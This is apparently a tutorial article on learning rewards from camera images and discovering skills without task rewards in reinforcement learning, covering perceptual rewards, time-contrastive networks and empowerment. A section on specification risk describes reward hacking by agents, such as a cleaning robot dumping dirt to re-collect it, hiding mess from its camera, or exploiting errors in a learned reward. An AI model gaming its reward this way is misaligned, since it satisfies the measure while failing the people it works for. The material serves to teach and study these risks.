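# Learning rewards and skills from unlabelled observations: perceptual rewards, skill discovery and their specification risks

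## What a reward function does and how one can be obtained without writing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number computed by a reward function, which a person normally writes. Writing this function is easy for a board game, whose rules already define winning, but hard for a robot that sees only through a camera, because the images aren't labelled with rewards.

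Since about 2016, researchers have developed two ways to train agents without a hand-written reward. In the first, perceptual rewards, a learned model computes the reward from camera images. In the second, skill discovery, the agent initially trains without a task and is rewarded for behaving in many ways that an observer could tell apart. Both carry specification risk, the risk that the objective an agent trains on differs from what its designers want.

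### The loop, with a robot at a door

A robot arm learning to open a door might receive only colour images from a camera above its shoulder. The *state* is the full physical situation at one moment, including the door's angle, the handle's position and the speed of each joint. The *observation* is the part that reaches the robot, here the camera image. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, here motor commands. After each action, the arm moves and the camera delivers the next image. At each step the reward function also returns a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these numbers.

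The total is the *return*. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step ten adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return, so a policy that opens the door sooner has a higher return.

An observation may not reveal the full state. A single image, for example, may not show whether the latch has released or which way the door is swinging. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the simplest remedy, giving the policy the last few frames together, and notes that this loses anything that happened earlier. A reward computed from images likewise cannot depend on anything the images do not show.

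The obvious reward for the door is 1 when it stands open and 0 otherwise. That is correct and nearly useless, since an untrained arm may flail for days without turning the handle, and every attempt scores zero. Designers therefore often add partial credit, which brings trouble of its own. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it over and over and forget about winning. A proof from 1999, which Murphy recounts, identifies a safe form of partial credit. Choose any function Φ that rates states, and add

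$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from state s to state s′. If Φ is the angle of the door and γ is 1, swinging it 30 degrees open earns 30 points and letting it fall back loses 30, so flapping the door gains nothing. But somebody has to measure the angle.

### Why the reward is hard to write

In a laboratory, researchers can add sensors to supply the reward. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, mounted a motion sensor in a door handle to provide the reward for their comparison method, but every further door would need its own sensor. Pouring a drink is harder to measure. They point out that a device for measuring the pour or the tilt of the container would be complicated and would change how the scene looks to the camera. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, note that people who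 train robots from images often resort to motion capture or a purpose-built vision system to obtain the reward.

The difficulty remains even though language models can now write reward functions as code. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that such code works well in simulators, where a variable for the door's angle already exists. Outside simulators, the relevant variables are usually noisy, incomplete or missing.

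Even with good sensors, a designer can measure the wrong thing. The standard example is a cleaning robot. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn those who set performance measures that "you often get what you ask for". An agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load each morning and clean that. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition of the same textbook, a vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt back on the floor and picks it up again. Suppose the floor holds 10 grams of dirt and each gram cleaned up scores a point. A robot that cleans the floor once scores only 10 points, while one that keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again scores 200 after twenty rounds, which makes it the better cleaner by the written measure.

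The textbook fixes this by scoring the floor, for instance with one point per clean square per time step. As a general rule, it recommends measuring what one wants in the environment rather than how one expects the agent to behave. The 1995 version notes, however, that the cleanliness of a floor is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

A perceptual reward can use a camera to measure what a robot has achieved, but the reward then depends on what the camera shows rather than on the actual state of the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess. It can earn that reward by shutting its eyes or by covering the mess with something opaque. Fu and colleagues note that such a robot gets no direct signal of whether the room is clean. It has only an estimate, and training optimizes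 that estimate.

### Where else the signal can come from

If nobody writes the reward function, information about success has to come from another source. Researchers have mainly used five sources, each of which still involves some human input.

One way to obtain a reward function without writing it is to extract it from a demonstration, a recording of a person or robot doing the task. A robot can't directly copy the movements in a video of a human hand, because the video contains no motor commands and a gripper is built differently from a hand. With a reward extracted from the video, the robot can find its own movements by trial and error, and the reward only has to detect the right result. Somebody still has to perform the task and film it.

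Inverse reinforcement learning starts with good behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that does well under a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because all behaviour then scores equally. A video of someone opening a door fits a reward for an open door, but also a reward for a lowered handle or for a hand that moves to the right. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason. More footage of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity, which, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress, remains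 even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They also found that if an agent acts with a controlled amount of randomness, its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. Without such data, a method needs a further assumption to choose among the possible rewards. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

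Supplying a goal image takes less human effort. For a door-opening task, someone photographs the open door, and the reward rises as the robot's current view comes closer to the photograph. Closeness is usually measured as the distance between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a network represents images. Sermanet and colleagues object that the robot must be able to reach a scene that looks much like the photograph, which rules out a door of another colour. They also object that one photograph does not show which parts matter, so a shadow across the door may count for as much as whether it is open. Fu and colleagues replace the single image with many examples of success. Like a goal image, these show only the outcome and not how to reach it, so the person who supplies them need not know how to do the task. A classifier learns to separate successes from other states, and its output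 becomes the reward.

The order of video frames supplies a third kind of signal. In a recording of a successful attempt, later frames mostly lie nearer the goal, so a model can learn to estimate progress using the frame number as its only label. For example, frame 20 of 50 gets the target 0.4. The method needs no manual annotation, so it can scale to large video collections, but people must still provide recordings of successful attempts. Its weakness is that it assumes progress keeps pace with time. Zhang and colleagues note that a robot may spend a long while searching or aligning and then suddenly complete a step. *Yuheng* (2026), a paper on progress models for robots, attributes over-optimistic scores on attempts that stall or lose progress to this kind of training.

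With a *vision-language model*, a network trained on images together with text, a person can specify a task in one sentence, such as "the door is open". The model rates how well the camera image fits the sentence, and the rating serves as the reward. Zhang and colleagues regard such ratings as a rough semantic guide, not a calibrated measure of progress, and engineers often have to rescale them, set thresholds or reword the prompt. *RoboReward* (January 2026) reported that the models then available judged robot tasks far less well than they judged images or text.

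An agent can learn diverse behaviours without a picture or description of success. A *skill* is a policy conditioned on a fixed code z, so that each value of z produces its own consistent behaviour. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) reward an agent when a classifier can identify which skill is in use from the states the agent visits. This postpones specifying the task until the agent has its repertoire, when somebody must provide a task reward to pick out a useful skill or refine it.

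### Entropy and mutual information

"Can tell which skill it is using" has an exact meaning, which rests on two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a random quantity is:

$$H[X] = -\sum_x p(x)\,\ln p(x)$$

An outcome that is certain has entropy 0. Two equally likely outcomes have entropy ln 2, about 0.693, and four have ln 4, about 1.386. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, which Eysenbach and colleagues use. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

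*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a skill Z and a state S,

$$I(S;Z) = H[Z] - H[Z \mid S]$$

This is the uncertainty about the skill before anyone looks at the state, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose an agent uses each of two skills half the time in a house with four rooms, A to D. An observer sees which room the agent is in and guesses the skill.

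| Where the skills go | Uncertainty before looking | Uncertainty after looking | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roam all four rooms equally | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Skill 1 divides its time between A and B, skill 2 between B and C | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Skill 1 divides its time between A and B, skill 2 between C and D | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Skill 1 stays in A, skill 2 stays in B | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

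In the second row, the agent is in room B half the time, and there the observer can only guess between two equally likely skills, so the remaining uncertainty is half of 0.693. In the last two rows, the observer can always identify the skill from the room. Both rows have the same mutual information, although one agent uses the whole house and the other stays in two rooms. With two skills, mutual information can't exceed 0.693, and it alone gives the agent no reason to explore further after reaching that value.

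### Three ways for an objective to be wrong

Amodei and colleagues trace wrong objectives to two mechanisms. In *reward hacking*, the agent gains high measured reward without doing what the designers meant to measure. *Negative side effects* are damage to things that the objective leaves out. These categories sort accidents by where the technical design went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems Amodei and colleagues describe with real-world cases, and argues that this approach omits other dimensions of the cases. Technical causes are still the place to start for learned rewards and discovered skills, but reward hacking needs to be divided in two because different tests reveal its two forms.

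A learned reward can track the wrong feature. If every open door in the training videos happens to catch the light, the reward may respond to brightness. This fault exists before any policy trains on the reward, and a tester can look for it with an open door in shadow and a closed one in sunshine. Some wrong features pass such tests. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot's use of bleach rises and falls with how much it cleans, so bleach use looks like a fair measure of work. Once bleach use becomes the reward, the robot pours bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

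Optimisation can also find an *exploitable error* in a score that tracks the right thing nearly everywhere. For example, a door reward might judge 999 of every 1,000 recorded images correctly. But training searches for whatever scores highest rather than sampling images at random, so one pose of the gripper in front of the lens that the model scores as an open door may be enough for the policy to earn the reward without opening the door. A small colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, and Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned reward may be open to hacking if it takes extreme values along even one dimension of its input. Tests on recorded images can easily miss such errors, because the recordings may contain nothing like the states that the policy later reaches. The same paper suggests training the reward in advance and then freezing it, which stops the agent from influencing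 it but also prevents further learning from correcting errors discovered later.

The remaining risk is *indifference*, where the objective gives wanted and unwanted behaviour the same score. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, as Amodei and colleagues point out. A reward for an open door is the same whether the robot turned the handle or tore it off. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the score is already accurate. The objective lacks information about what people care about, and skill discovery starts with none. For example, the figures in the table would not change if entering room D broke something valuable.

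Amodei and colleagues make a similar observation about *empowerment*, the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and its future state. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses gets at most one bit from that choice. The agent in the four-room house also gets one bit by sitting in room A under one skill and in room B under the other.

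## Rewards from pre-trained image features and unlabelled video, 2016–2017

### Closeness to a target image

Before 2016, researchers who wanted a reward from camera images usually relied on a goal image. Comparing it with the camera's view pixel by pixel works badly, because the two may differ in as many pixels when a small block is two centimetres from its target as when it is ten centimetres away. Several groups therefore compared embeddings of the two images.

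Wahlström, Schön and Deisenroth (2015), in *From Pixels to Torques*, trained an *autoencoder*, a network that squeezes an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A second network predicts how those numbers change when the motors act. The controller then looks for the motor commands u that minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert z_t - z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert u_t\rVert^2$$

Here z_t is the predicted embedding at step t, z_goal is the embedding of the target image, and λ sets how heavily effort is penalised. This is a cost function, which is a reward with its sign reversed. *Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015) used a cost function of the same form, but trained the embedding so that linear equations could predict each next step.

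Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, applied the idea to a real robot. Their autoencoder must encode each image as the positions of a few points, so it records where objects are more than what they look like. The robot scooped a bag of rice into a bowl in 9 of 10 trials, while a controller without vision never succeeded. It hung a loop of rope on a hook in 60 of 70 trials, compared with 7 for the controller without vision.

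To define these tasks, people gave the robot a photograph, the final position of its gripper and, for the rice task, an intermediate goal with the spatula under the bag. Some of the learned points followed changes in lighting and camera exposure, so Finn and colleagues filmed the target scene for two seconds and discarded every point that did not appear in all fifty images. Without this step, the controller became unstable in a simpler task, pushing a toy block.

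Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, tried target images on video games and a simulated robot face. They described each image by the directions of the edges in it, which leaves out colour and texture, and computed the reward from the distance D between the two descriptions:

$$F = \frac{1}{e^{D}}$$

A perfect match earns 1 and a distance of 3 earns about 0.05. The target can be an artificial image. For Breakout, a game in which the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, it was a black screen. For Flappy Bird, it was a picture of the bird between two pipes, which the researchers made in a paint program. Both agents ended with higher scores than agents trained on the games' internal variables. The Breakout comparison is weak, though, because the agent trained on internal variables got worse during training and probably had a badly tuned learning rate.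 The simulated face learned to look surprised from videos of people. Its happy expression had the right features, a wide and slightly open mouth, but training never stabilised.

This reward is always positive, so an agent can collect it indefinitely by never finishing. With the discount factor Edwards and colleagues used, 0.99, staying at a distance of 3 forever gives a total discounted reward of 0.05 / 0.01, or about 5, while reaching the target and ending the episode gives 1. They acknowledged the problem and dealt with it by limiting the number of steps. The constant positive reward also weakens the evidence from the games, because it gives an agent a reason to stay alive even if the similarity score is meaningless, and staying alive is most of what Flappy Bird requires. The researchers therefore played the games themselves and inspected the screens with the highest and lowest rewards,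 which looked right.

Sermanet, Xu and Levine object that a target image requires the robot to reproduce nearly the same scene and doesn't show which part of the scene matters. Both objections apply to all of this work, to varying degrees. Using edge directions makes the colour of a door irrelevant, and Edwards and colleagues could crop the target to the part that mattered, as they did with the bird and the pipes. But in both cases a person decided beforehand what the reward should ignore.

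Target images can also make a goal seem closer than it is. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) measured this weakness in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a doorway, where a ball just across the wall from its goal looks as if it has almost arrived but still has to go round through the door. A planner that used raw distance between the features of a modern pre-trained network reached the goal in 54% of 50 cases, and in only 6 of the 25 where the goal was in the other room. A small correction, trained mainly on the order of frames in the planner's own successful runs, raised these figures to 98% and 24 of 25.

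Target images are still attractive because they are so easy to obtain. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a robot's attempts by their distance to a bank of successful final images, using the visual network already in the robot's policy. Their robot succeeds in 56% of trials after imitation training, but they have not yet tested the reward.

### From a dozen videos to a reward

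Sermanet, Xu and Levine replaced the single target image with about a dozen short smartphone videos of the task. With several examples, what matters can be inferred from the data, because whatever differs between successful videos can't be essential. But a dozen videos is very little data for learning anything about images.

Sermanet and colleagues therefore used Inception to describe each frame. Other researchers had trained this network to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Levine and Sermanet (2017) explain the choice in *Teaching Robots to Understand Semantic Concepts*, a post on Google's research blog, by noting that such features respond to what is in a picture and change little with lighting or appearance. Sermanet and colleagues used the output of every layer from the middle of the network upwards, 1,453,824 numbers per frame, and never retrained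 the network.

The next step was to turn the videos into a reward. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* is a standard method for this, which assumes that a demonstrator produces a sequence of states with a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_T) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t)\Big)$$

A sequence with one more point of reward is e (about 2.7) times as likely. Learning means finding the R that makes the demonstrations probable. The difficulty is computing Z, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This requires summing over every physically possible sequence, which is infeasible with more than a million features per frame. Estimating Z by sampling takes many trials and, with a flexible reward model, tends to overfit a small set of demonstrations.

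Sermanet and colleagues made the problem easy with two drastic assumptions. They assumed that every sequence is physically possible, and that each feature at each moment is independent of all the others. The probability then breaks into a separate factor for every feature. If each factor is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the reward is its logarithm. Leaving out a constant, that is

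$$R_i(s_i) = -\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

Learning now consists of computing a mean and a spread (σ) for each feature. If a frame's value is 2 away from the mean, the penalty is 2 for a feature that barely varies in the demonstrations (σ = 1), but only 0.125 for one that varies a lot (σ = 4). So when a shadow crosses the door differently in every video, the features that respond to it add little to the penalty, without anyone having to specify that shadows are irrelevant.

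The videos need to differ in ways that don't matter to the task, because the method counts anything they all share as part of success. The simplified method ignores physics, so it also treats a feature that all possible sequences share as something the demonstrator was trying to achieve. In the full method, Z accounts for such a feature, so it gives no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

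### Cutting the video into steps

One Gaussian per feature describes a single goal, but opening a door involves reaching for the handle before the door moves. The method therefore splits each video into steps and fits a separate reward to each. It searches for the splits that make the frames within each step as similar as possible, measured by the average standard deviation.

Take a video of six frames and a single feature with the values 1, 1, 2, 8, 9, 9. There are five places to cut it in two:

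| First segment | Second segment | Standard deviations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 8, 9, 9 | 0 and 3.54 | 1.77 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 8, 9, 9 | 0 and 2.92 | 1.46 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 8, 9, 9 | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1, 1, 2, 8 | 9, 9 | 2.92 and 0 | 1.46 |
| 1, 1, 2, 8, 9 | 9 | 3.54 and 0 | 1.77 |

The algorithm chooses the middle cut, where the value jumps from 2 to 8. To find more steps, it tries every first cut and repeats the search on the remainder. A segment of one frame always has a standard deviation of 0, so the user sets a minimum segment length as well as the number of steps. When the pouring videos were split in two, the cut usually fell where the glass was about half full. This is a clear visual change, but a person would be unlikely to divide the task there.

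Cutting works only on a complete video, and a robot needs its reward while it is still moving. The segments therefore serve as training labels for *step classifiers*, which judge from one frame which step it belongs to. The researchers tried two kinds. One is an ordinary linear classifier on all 1.45 million features. The other keeps only the 32 features that best separate the frames of a step from all other frames, ranking each feature by

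$$5\,\lvert\mu^+-\mu^-\rvert-(\sigma^++\sigma^-)$$

where plus marks the frames of the step and minus marks the rest. With both standard deviations at 0.5, a feature that averages 3 inside the step and 1 outside scores 9, and one that averages 1.2 and 1 scores 0. The selection is essential to this classifier. In the pouring test its accuracy was good with 32 to 64 features and fell to zero at 8,192.

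The formula for the feature-selection reward in the paper's appendix is missing a minus sign, which matters to anyone reimplementing it. The text describes the reward as the log-probability of a Gaussian, so the squared distance should have a minus sign in front of it, as in the equation for R_i above. The printed formula gives a frame a higher reward the less it resembles the step. The good test results suggest that the error is only in the printed formula.

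Finally, the scores for the separate steps become one reward:

$$R=\sum_{i=2}^{n}R_i\,2^{\,i-1}$$

The sum starts at 2 because the first step is the resting position, which deserves no reward. Each later step counts twice as much as the one before. In a three-step pouring task, suppose the classifier for "pouring" gives 0.9 and the one for "glass full" gives 0.2. The reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.6. If the glass then fills and the scores change to 0 and 1, the reward rises to 4. In a trial of fixed length, a robot that moves on therefore earns more than one that keeps pouring forever, as long as the classifiers are right. (The paper's plot of a three-step pouring reward runs only from 0 to 2, so the researchers must have rescaled it.)

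### How well the rewards worked

Sermanet and colleagues compared the step classifiers' output with steps that people had marked in test videos. They measured *Jaccard overlap*, the number of frames that both the classifier and the people marked as a given step, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. If the true step covers frames 11 to 20 and the classifier reports 16 to 25, they share 5 frames out of 15, an overlap of 33%. The baseline gave random answers.

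| Task | Random | 32 selected features | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, 2 steps | 33.6% | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Door, 3 steps | 25.5% | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| Pouring, 2 steps | 31.1% | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Pouring, 3 steps | 25.1% | 40.0% | 49.6% |

Both classifiers clearly beat the baseline on average, but some individual results were weak. When pouring was split into three steps, the linear classifier's overlap for the middle step was 37.2%, below the 38.8% for random answers.

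The main test used a real robot arm with seven joints. The comparison reward came from a motion sensor in the door handle. Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2016) describe this set-up in *Path Integral Guided Policy Search*. They recorded the sensor's readings while a person guided the arm through opening the door, and the reward was highest when later readings matched the recorded ones. The sensor gives no information until the handle moves, so they added enough random variation to the arm's movements for the arm to touch the handle in at least 10% of trials.

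Sermanet, Xu and Levine replaced the sensor with their image reward. The robot started from a hand-guided demonstration that opened the door about one time in ten, then trained for 11 iterations of 10 trials each. With the image reward, it reached a 100% success rate and learned at least as fast as with the sensor. This was true even when the videos used to learn the reward showed only human hands, or other doors. Any extra speed may be because a camera image changes as the gripper approaches, whereas the sensor's reading does not.

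Classifiers with a 75% overlap could train a policy that never fails largely because of how the learning algorithm uses the reward. After each batch of ten trials, it averages their motor commands, weighting each trial by the exponential of its total reward. If two trials score 2 and 4 and the scaling factor is 1, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the new policy mostly reproduces the better trial. The reward therefore only has to be higher for trials that open the door, not accurate in absolute terms. At the initial success rate of 10%, about two batches in three contain at least one such trial.

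For the same reason, the experiment is a mild test of the reward. The policy used no visual input and was a fixed sequence of motor commands with small corrections based on the joint positions. The algorithm also limited how much the policy could change per iteration. The 110 trials stayed close to a working demonstration, so the policy had little chance of reaching a position that the classifiers would wrongly score as an open door. Agents with more freedom later found such errors in other image rewards.

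In three test videos, the reward for a hand on the door handle was noisy or wrong. In one pouring video, the reward stayed flat while liquid ran into the glass. The researchers suspect this was because the liquid was nearly as transparent as the glass. In another, the reward was high from the start although the glass was empty. This second pouring error could be worse, because it would reward a robot for doing nothing rather than just leave it without guidance. The researchers never trained a robot on the pouring reward, so the effect of these errors on its behaviour is unknown.

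They also included some deliberately awkward cases, such as pouring from a closed bottle or into a glass that was already full. The reward tracked how full the glass looked rather than how the hand moved. This is right for a reward meant to measure results, provided the camera can show them. Physical contact is often harder to see than liquid. *TaRL* (September 2026) reported that a recent visual reward rose quickly as a gripper approached a part it had to assemble, then stopped rising on arrival because the camera could not show how the parts pressed together. A reward based on touch kept rising until the task was complete.

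### Where people still supplied information

The title of Sermanet, Xu and Levine's paper calls the rewards unsupervised, and nobody labelled the steps in the training videos. But the method still relied on human judgement. The image features had been pre-trained on ImageNet, whose photographs people had labelled by hand. People also chose what to film, and the demonstrations had to show the same steps in the same order from a fixed viewpoint.

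For the robot experiment, the researchers cropped the images to the door before computing any features, so they partly decided by hand which region of the image mattered. They also set the number of steps, which affects the quality of the reward, as the table shows. The starting policy already succeeded about 10% of the time because a person had moved the arm by hand. Levine and Sermanet report in their summary that the learned reward raised this to 100%, but the experiment does not show that it could have done so without that initial success.

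Newer methods can avoid some of these inputs but tend to need others instead. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) combines features from DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, with a written description of the goal. But its reward model learns to rank states in the same order as an existing reward function, which someone must supply for the training tasks.

### Two cameras as a source of labels

Training a network to name objects does little to make it register how full a cup is, because the label is the same either way. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained features for such differences directly, using two cameras and a clock as the only source of labels. Two people filmed the same scene with smartphones. In the pouring videos, one phone showed the pourer's own view while the other moved freely.

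Training uses three frames at a time. The *anchor* comes from one camera. The *positive* shows the same moment from the other camera, and may look quite different. The *negative* shows another moment in the same video, and may look nearly identical to the anchor. The network f turns each frame into an embedding of 32 numbers, and the *triplet loss* penalises it unless the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is, by at least a margin m:

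$$L=\max\big(0,\;\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2+m\big)$$

Suppose the margin m is 0.2, and the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative. The difference is 0.1, which is 0.1 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.1. Once training has increased the squared distance to the negative to 0.9, the difference exceeds the margin and the loss is 0.

To satisfy this condition, the embedding has to ignore everything that differs between the cameras, such as angle, distance, blur and background, and register whatever changes over time. Between two neighbouring moments of a pouring video, the main changes are in the position of the hand, the tilt of the bottle and the level of the liquid. A single-camera version uses another frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor as the positive. This removes the need for a second phone, but the positive looks almost the same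 as the anchor, so training does little to make the network ignore the viewpoint.

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues trained the network on 133 short pouring videos totalling about 11 minutes, starting from layers already trained on ImageNet. They tested whether the embedding could line up two new videos. For each frame of one video, they found the nearest frame of the other in the embedding and measured how far it was from the correct position. They also tested whether nearest neighbours agreed on five facts about the scene, such as whether liquid was flowing. Shuffle-and-learn, one of the methods they compared, trains a network to judge whether frames are in the right order.

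| Features | Alignment error | Error on the five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of frame | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet features | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Shuffle-and-learn | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Time-contrastive, one camera | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Time-contrastive, two cameras | 18.0–18.8% | 19.6–22.2% |

ImageNet features aligned the videos slightly worse than chance. The door experiment relied on features from the same kind of network but used them differently. Its reward came from a classifier that could give weight to the few useful features among 1.45 million. The alignment test used only the 2,048 numbers from the last layer before the network's own classification layer, and compared them by plain distance, which counts them all equally. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using ImageNet features for raw distance, as a simple target-image reward does, than against the features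 themselves.

Detecting liquid in a clear cup remained difficult. The best two-camera network misjudged whether the receiving cup contained liquid 27.7% of the time, no real improvement over shuffle-and-learn at 28.0%. Random choice was wrong 48.4% of the time.

### Pouring beads from one human video

To turn the embedding into a reward, the method compares the robot's camera image at each moment with the frame at the same moment of a human demonstration. If d is the distance between their embeddings, the reward is

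$$R=-\alpha d^2-\beta\sqrt{\gamma+d^2}$$

where α and β are weights and γ is a small constant. The two terms do different jobs. Take both weights as 1 and ignore γ. When d is 3, the squared term changes at a rate of 6 per unit of distance and the other term at a rate of 1, so the squared term drives large early corrections. When d is 0.1, the squared term has almost levelled off, at a rate of 0.2, while the other still changes at a rate of 1 and keeps refining the movement.

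This is still a target-image reward, but with a new target at every time step and an embedding that changes little with viewpoint. The robot gets guidance throughout the task, not only near the end, but it has to keep pace with the video, since a correct movement at half the speed would be compared with the wrong frames.

The researchers first used it in simulation, where an arm learned in 10 iterations of 10 trials to move plates from one dish rack to another. Then they gave a real arm a cup of orange beads and a single video of a person pouring liquid. Unlike the arm at the door, this one had no hand-guided demonstration and started from random movements, which the researchers made more varied at the wrist because pouring depends most on the wrist. At first the arm missed the target and spilled most of the beads. After 10 iterations of 10 trials each, it poured consistently.

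The measure of success was the weight of the beads in the receiving cup, up to a maximum of 189 grams. The reward never used this weight, so the result can't be an artefact of the embedding. The averages come from four runs per method. With a different human video the robot needed 20 iterations, which suggests that the choice of demonstration considerably affects the speed of learning.

The robot failed to learn the task with ImageNet features, shuffle-and-learn or the one-camera version of the time-contrastive network. The last two had trained on the same footage as the successful version, but without information about which different-looking frames showed the same moment. The robot needs this information because its camera shows the task from a different angle than the human video does.

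The robot's reward depended on more than the single video, because the embedding was trained on about an hour of footage related to the task. About 20 minutes showed people pouring, and another 20 showed them handling cups and bottles in other ways, such as tipping them over. A further 20 minutes showed robot arms moving cups in similar settings. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues found the robot clips important for matching the robot's movements to a person's. The footage needed no labels, but somebody had to think of ways pouring can go wrong and film them. The researchers also trained a separate network for each task, so a new skill would need new footage.

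*Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) describes the need for two synchronised cameras as a limitation, since most existing video, including nearly all video on the internet, shows a scene from only one viewpoint. *Moving Out* (2025) still uses time-contrastive embeddings and estimates progress by the distance from the first frame. But work on larger video collections has mostly relied on the order of frames within a single recording, as in *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns a reward from how far apart in time two frames are.

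## Learning skills by making them distinguishable, 2016–2018

For all the image rewards of 2016 and 2017, a person first showed the robot its task in a photograph or video. Over the same period, other researchers trained agents without specifying a task. The agents practised whatever they could do, and the reward measured how well an observer could tell one behaviour from another.

### Empowerment

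The idea grew out of empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions have on what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, trace it to work from 2005 by Klyubin and colleagues. For an agent in state s, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

where A is an action or a sequence of actions and S′ is the state that follows. The maximum means that the agent may choose its actions with whatever probabilities make their effects easiest to tell apart. If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of states within reach. Take a grid on which an agent can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. From open floor it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. From a corner it can reach only three, and the figure drops to 1.10.

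An agent that seeks high empowerment moves toward places where it has many options. Salge and colleagues compare this to owning a corkscrew, which most people prefer to have even with no bottle to open. They also warn that such an agent won't seek out a state that somebody else wants if the state offers little empowerment. For example, it wouldn't fetch a parcel from the end of a dead-end corridor.

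Computing empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation because the standard algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions. Five possible actions over ten steps already give 9.8 million sequences. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaced this enumeration with a neural network that predicts the actions from the first and last states. If the predictions are accurate, the actions must have affected the outcome. The method worked directly from images, but it still measured influence using sequences that the agent chooses in advance and carries out without adjusting to what it observes along the way.

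### Variational Intrinsic Control

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced the fixed sequences with policies that react to what happens. They call these policies options, and they are skills in the sense used here. Their method, VIC for short, picks a skill z with probability p(z), runs it until it stops, and asks a second network q to infer the skill from the final state. The reward is

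$$r=\ln q(z\mid s_{\text{final}})-\ln p(z)$$

which is high when the final state gives the skill away. In one test, the agent had 30 skills on a grid where a random push followed a fifth of its steps. Each skill learned to travel to its own small area and stay near it despite the pushes.

An agent's measured influence is much larger when it can react to events. On a noisy 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, an agent with 25 steps could reliably reach about 46 distinguishable places if it observed where it was as it moved, but only about 5 if it chose all its moves beforehand. Gregor and colleagues also built a grid on which some moves are traps and the safe moves depend on the current square. An agent that chooses its moves in advance rates the open area as nearly worthless and prefers to stay in a corridor, while one that observes its square before each move can use the whole area safely.

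Gregor and colleagues report two problems with this algorithm. It failed when they used neural networks in place of simpler functions, unless they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy fixed. It also discouraged exploration. When an agent enters an unfamiliar state, q has not been trained on that state and probably predicts the wrong skill, so the agent gets a low reward.

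They therefore wrote a second version, in which q infers the individual actions from the final observation, an easier target to learn. It ran on 40-by-40-pixel colour images from a simulated three-dimensional scene and reached an average empowerment of 5.4 nats, or about 221 distinguishable outcomes. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that this version's reward is biased when the environment is random, so training can settle on a suboptimal set of skills.

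### The DIAYN objective

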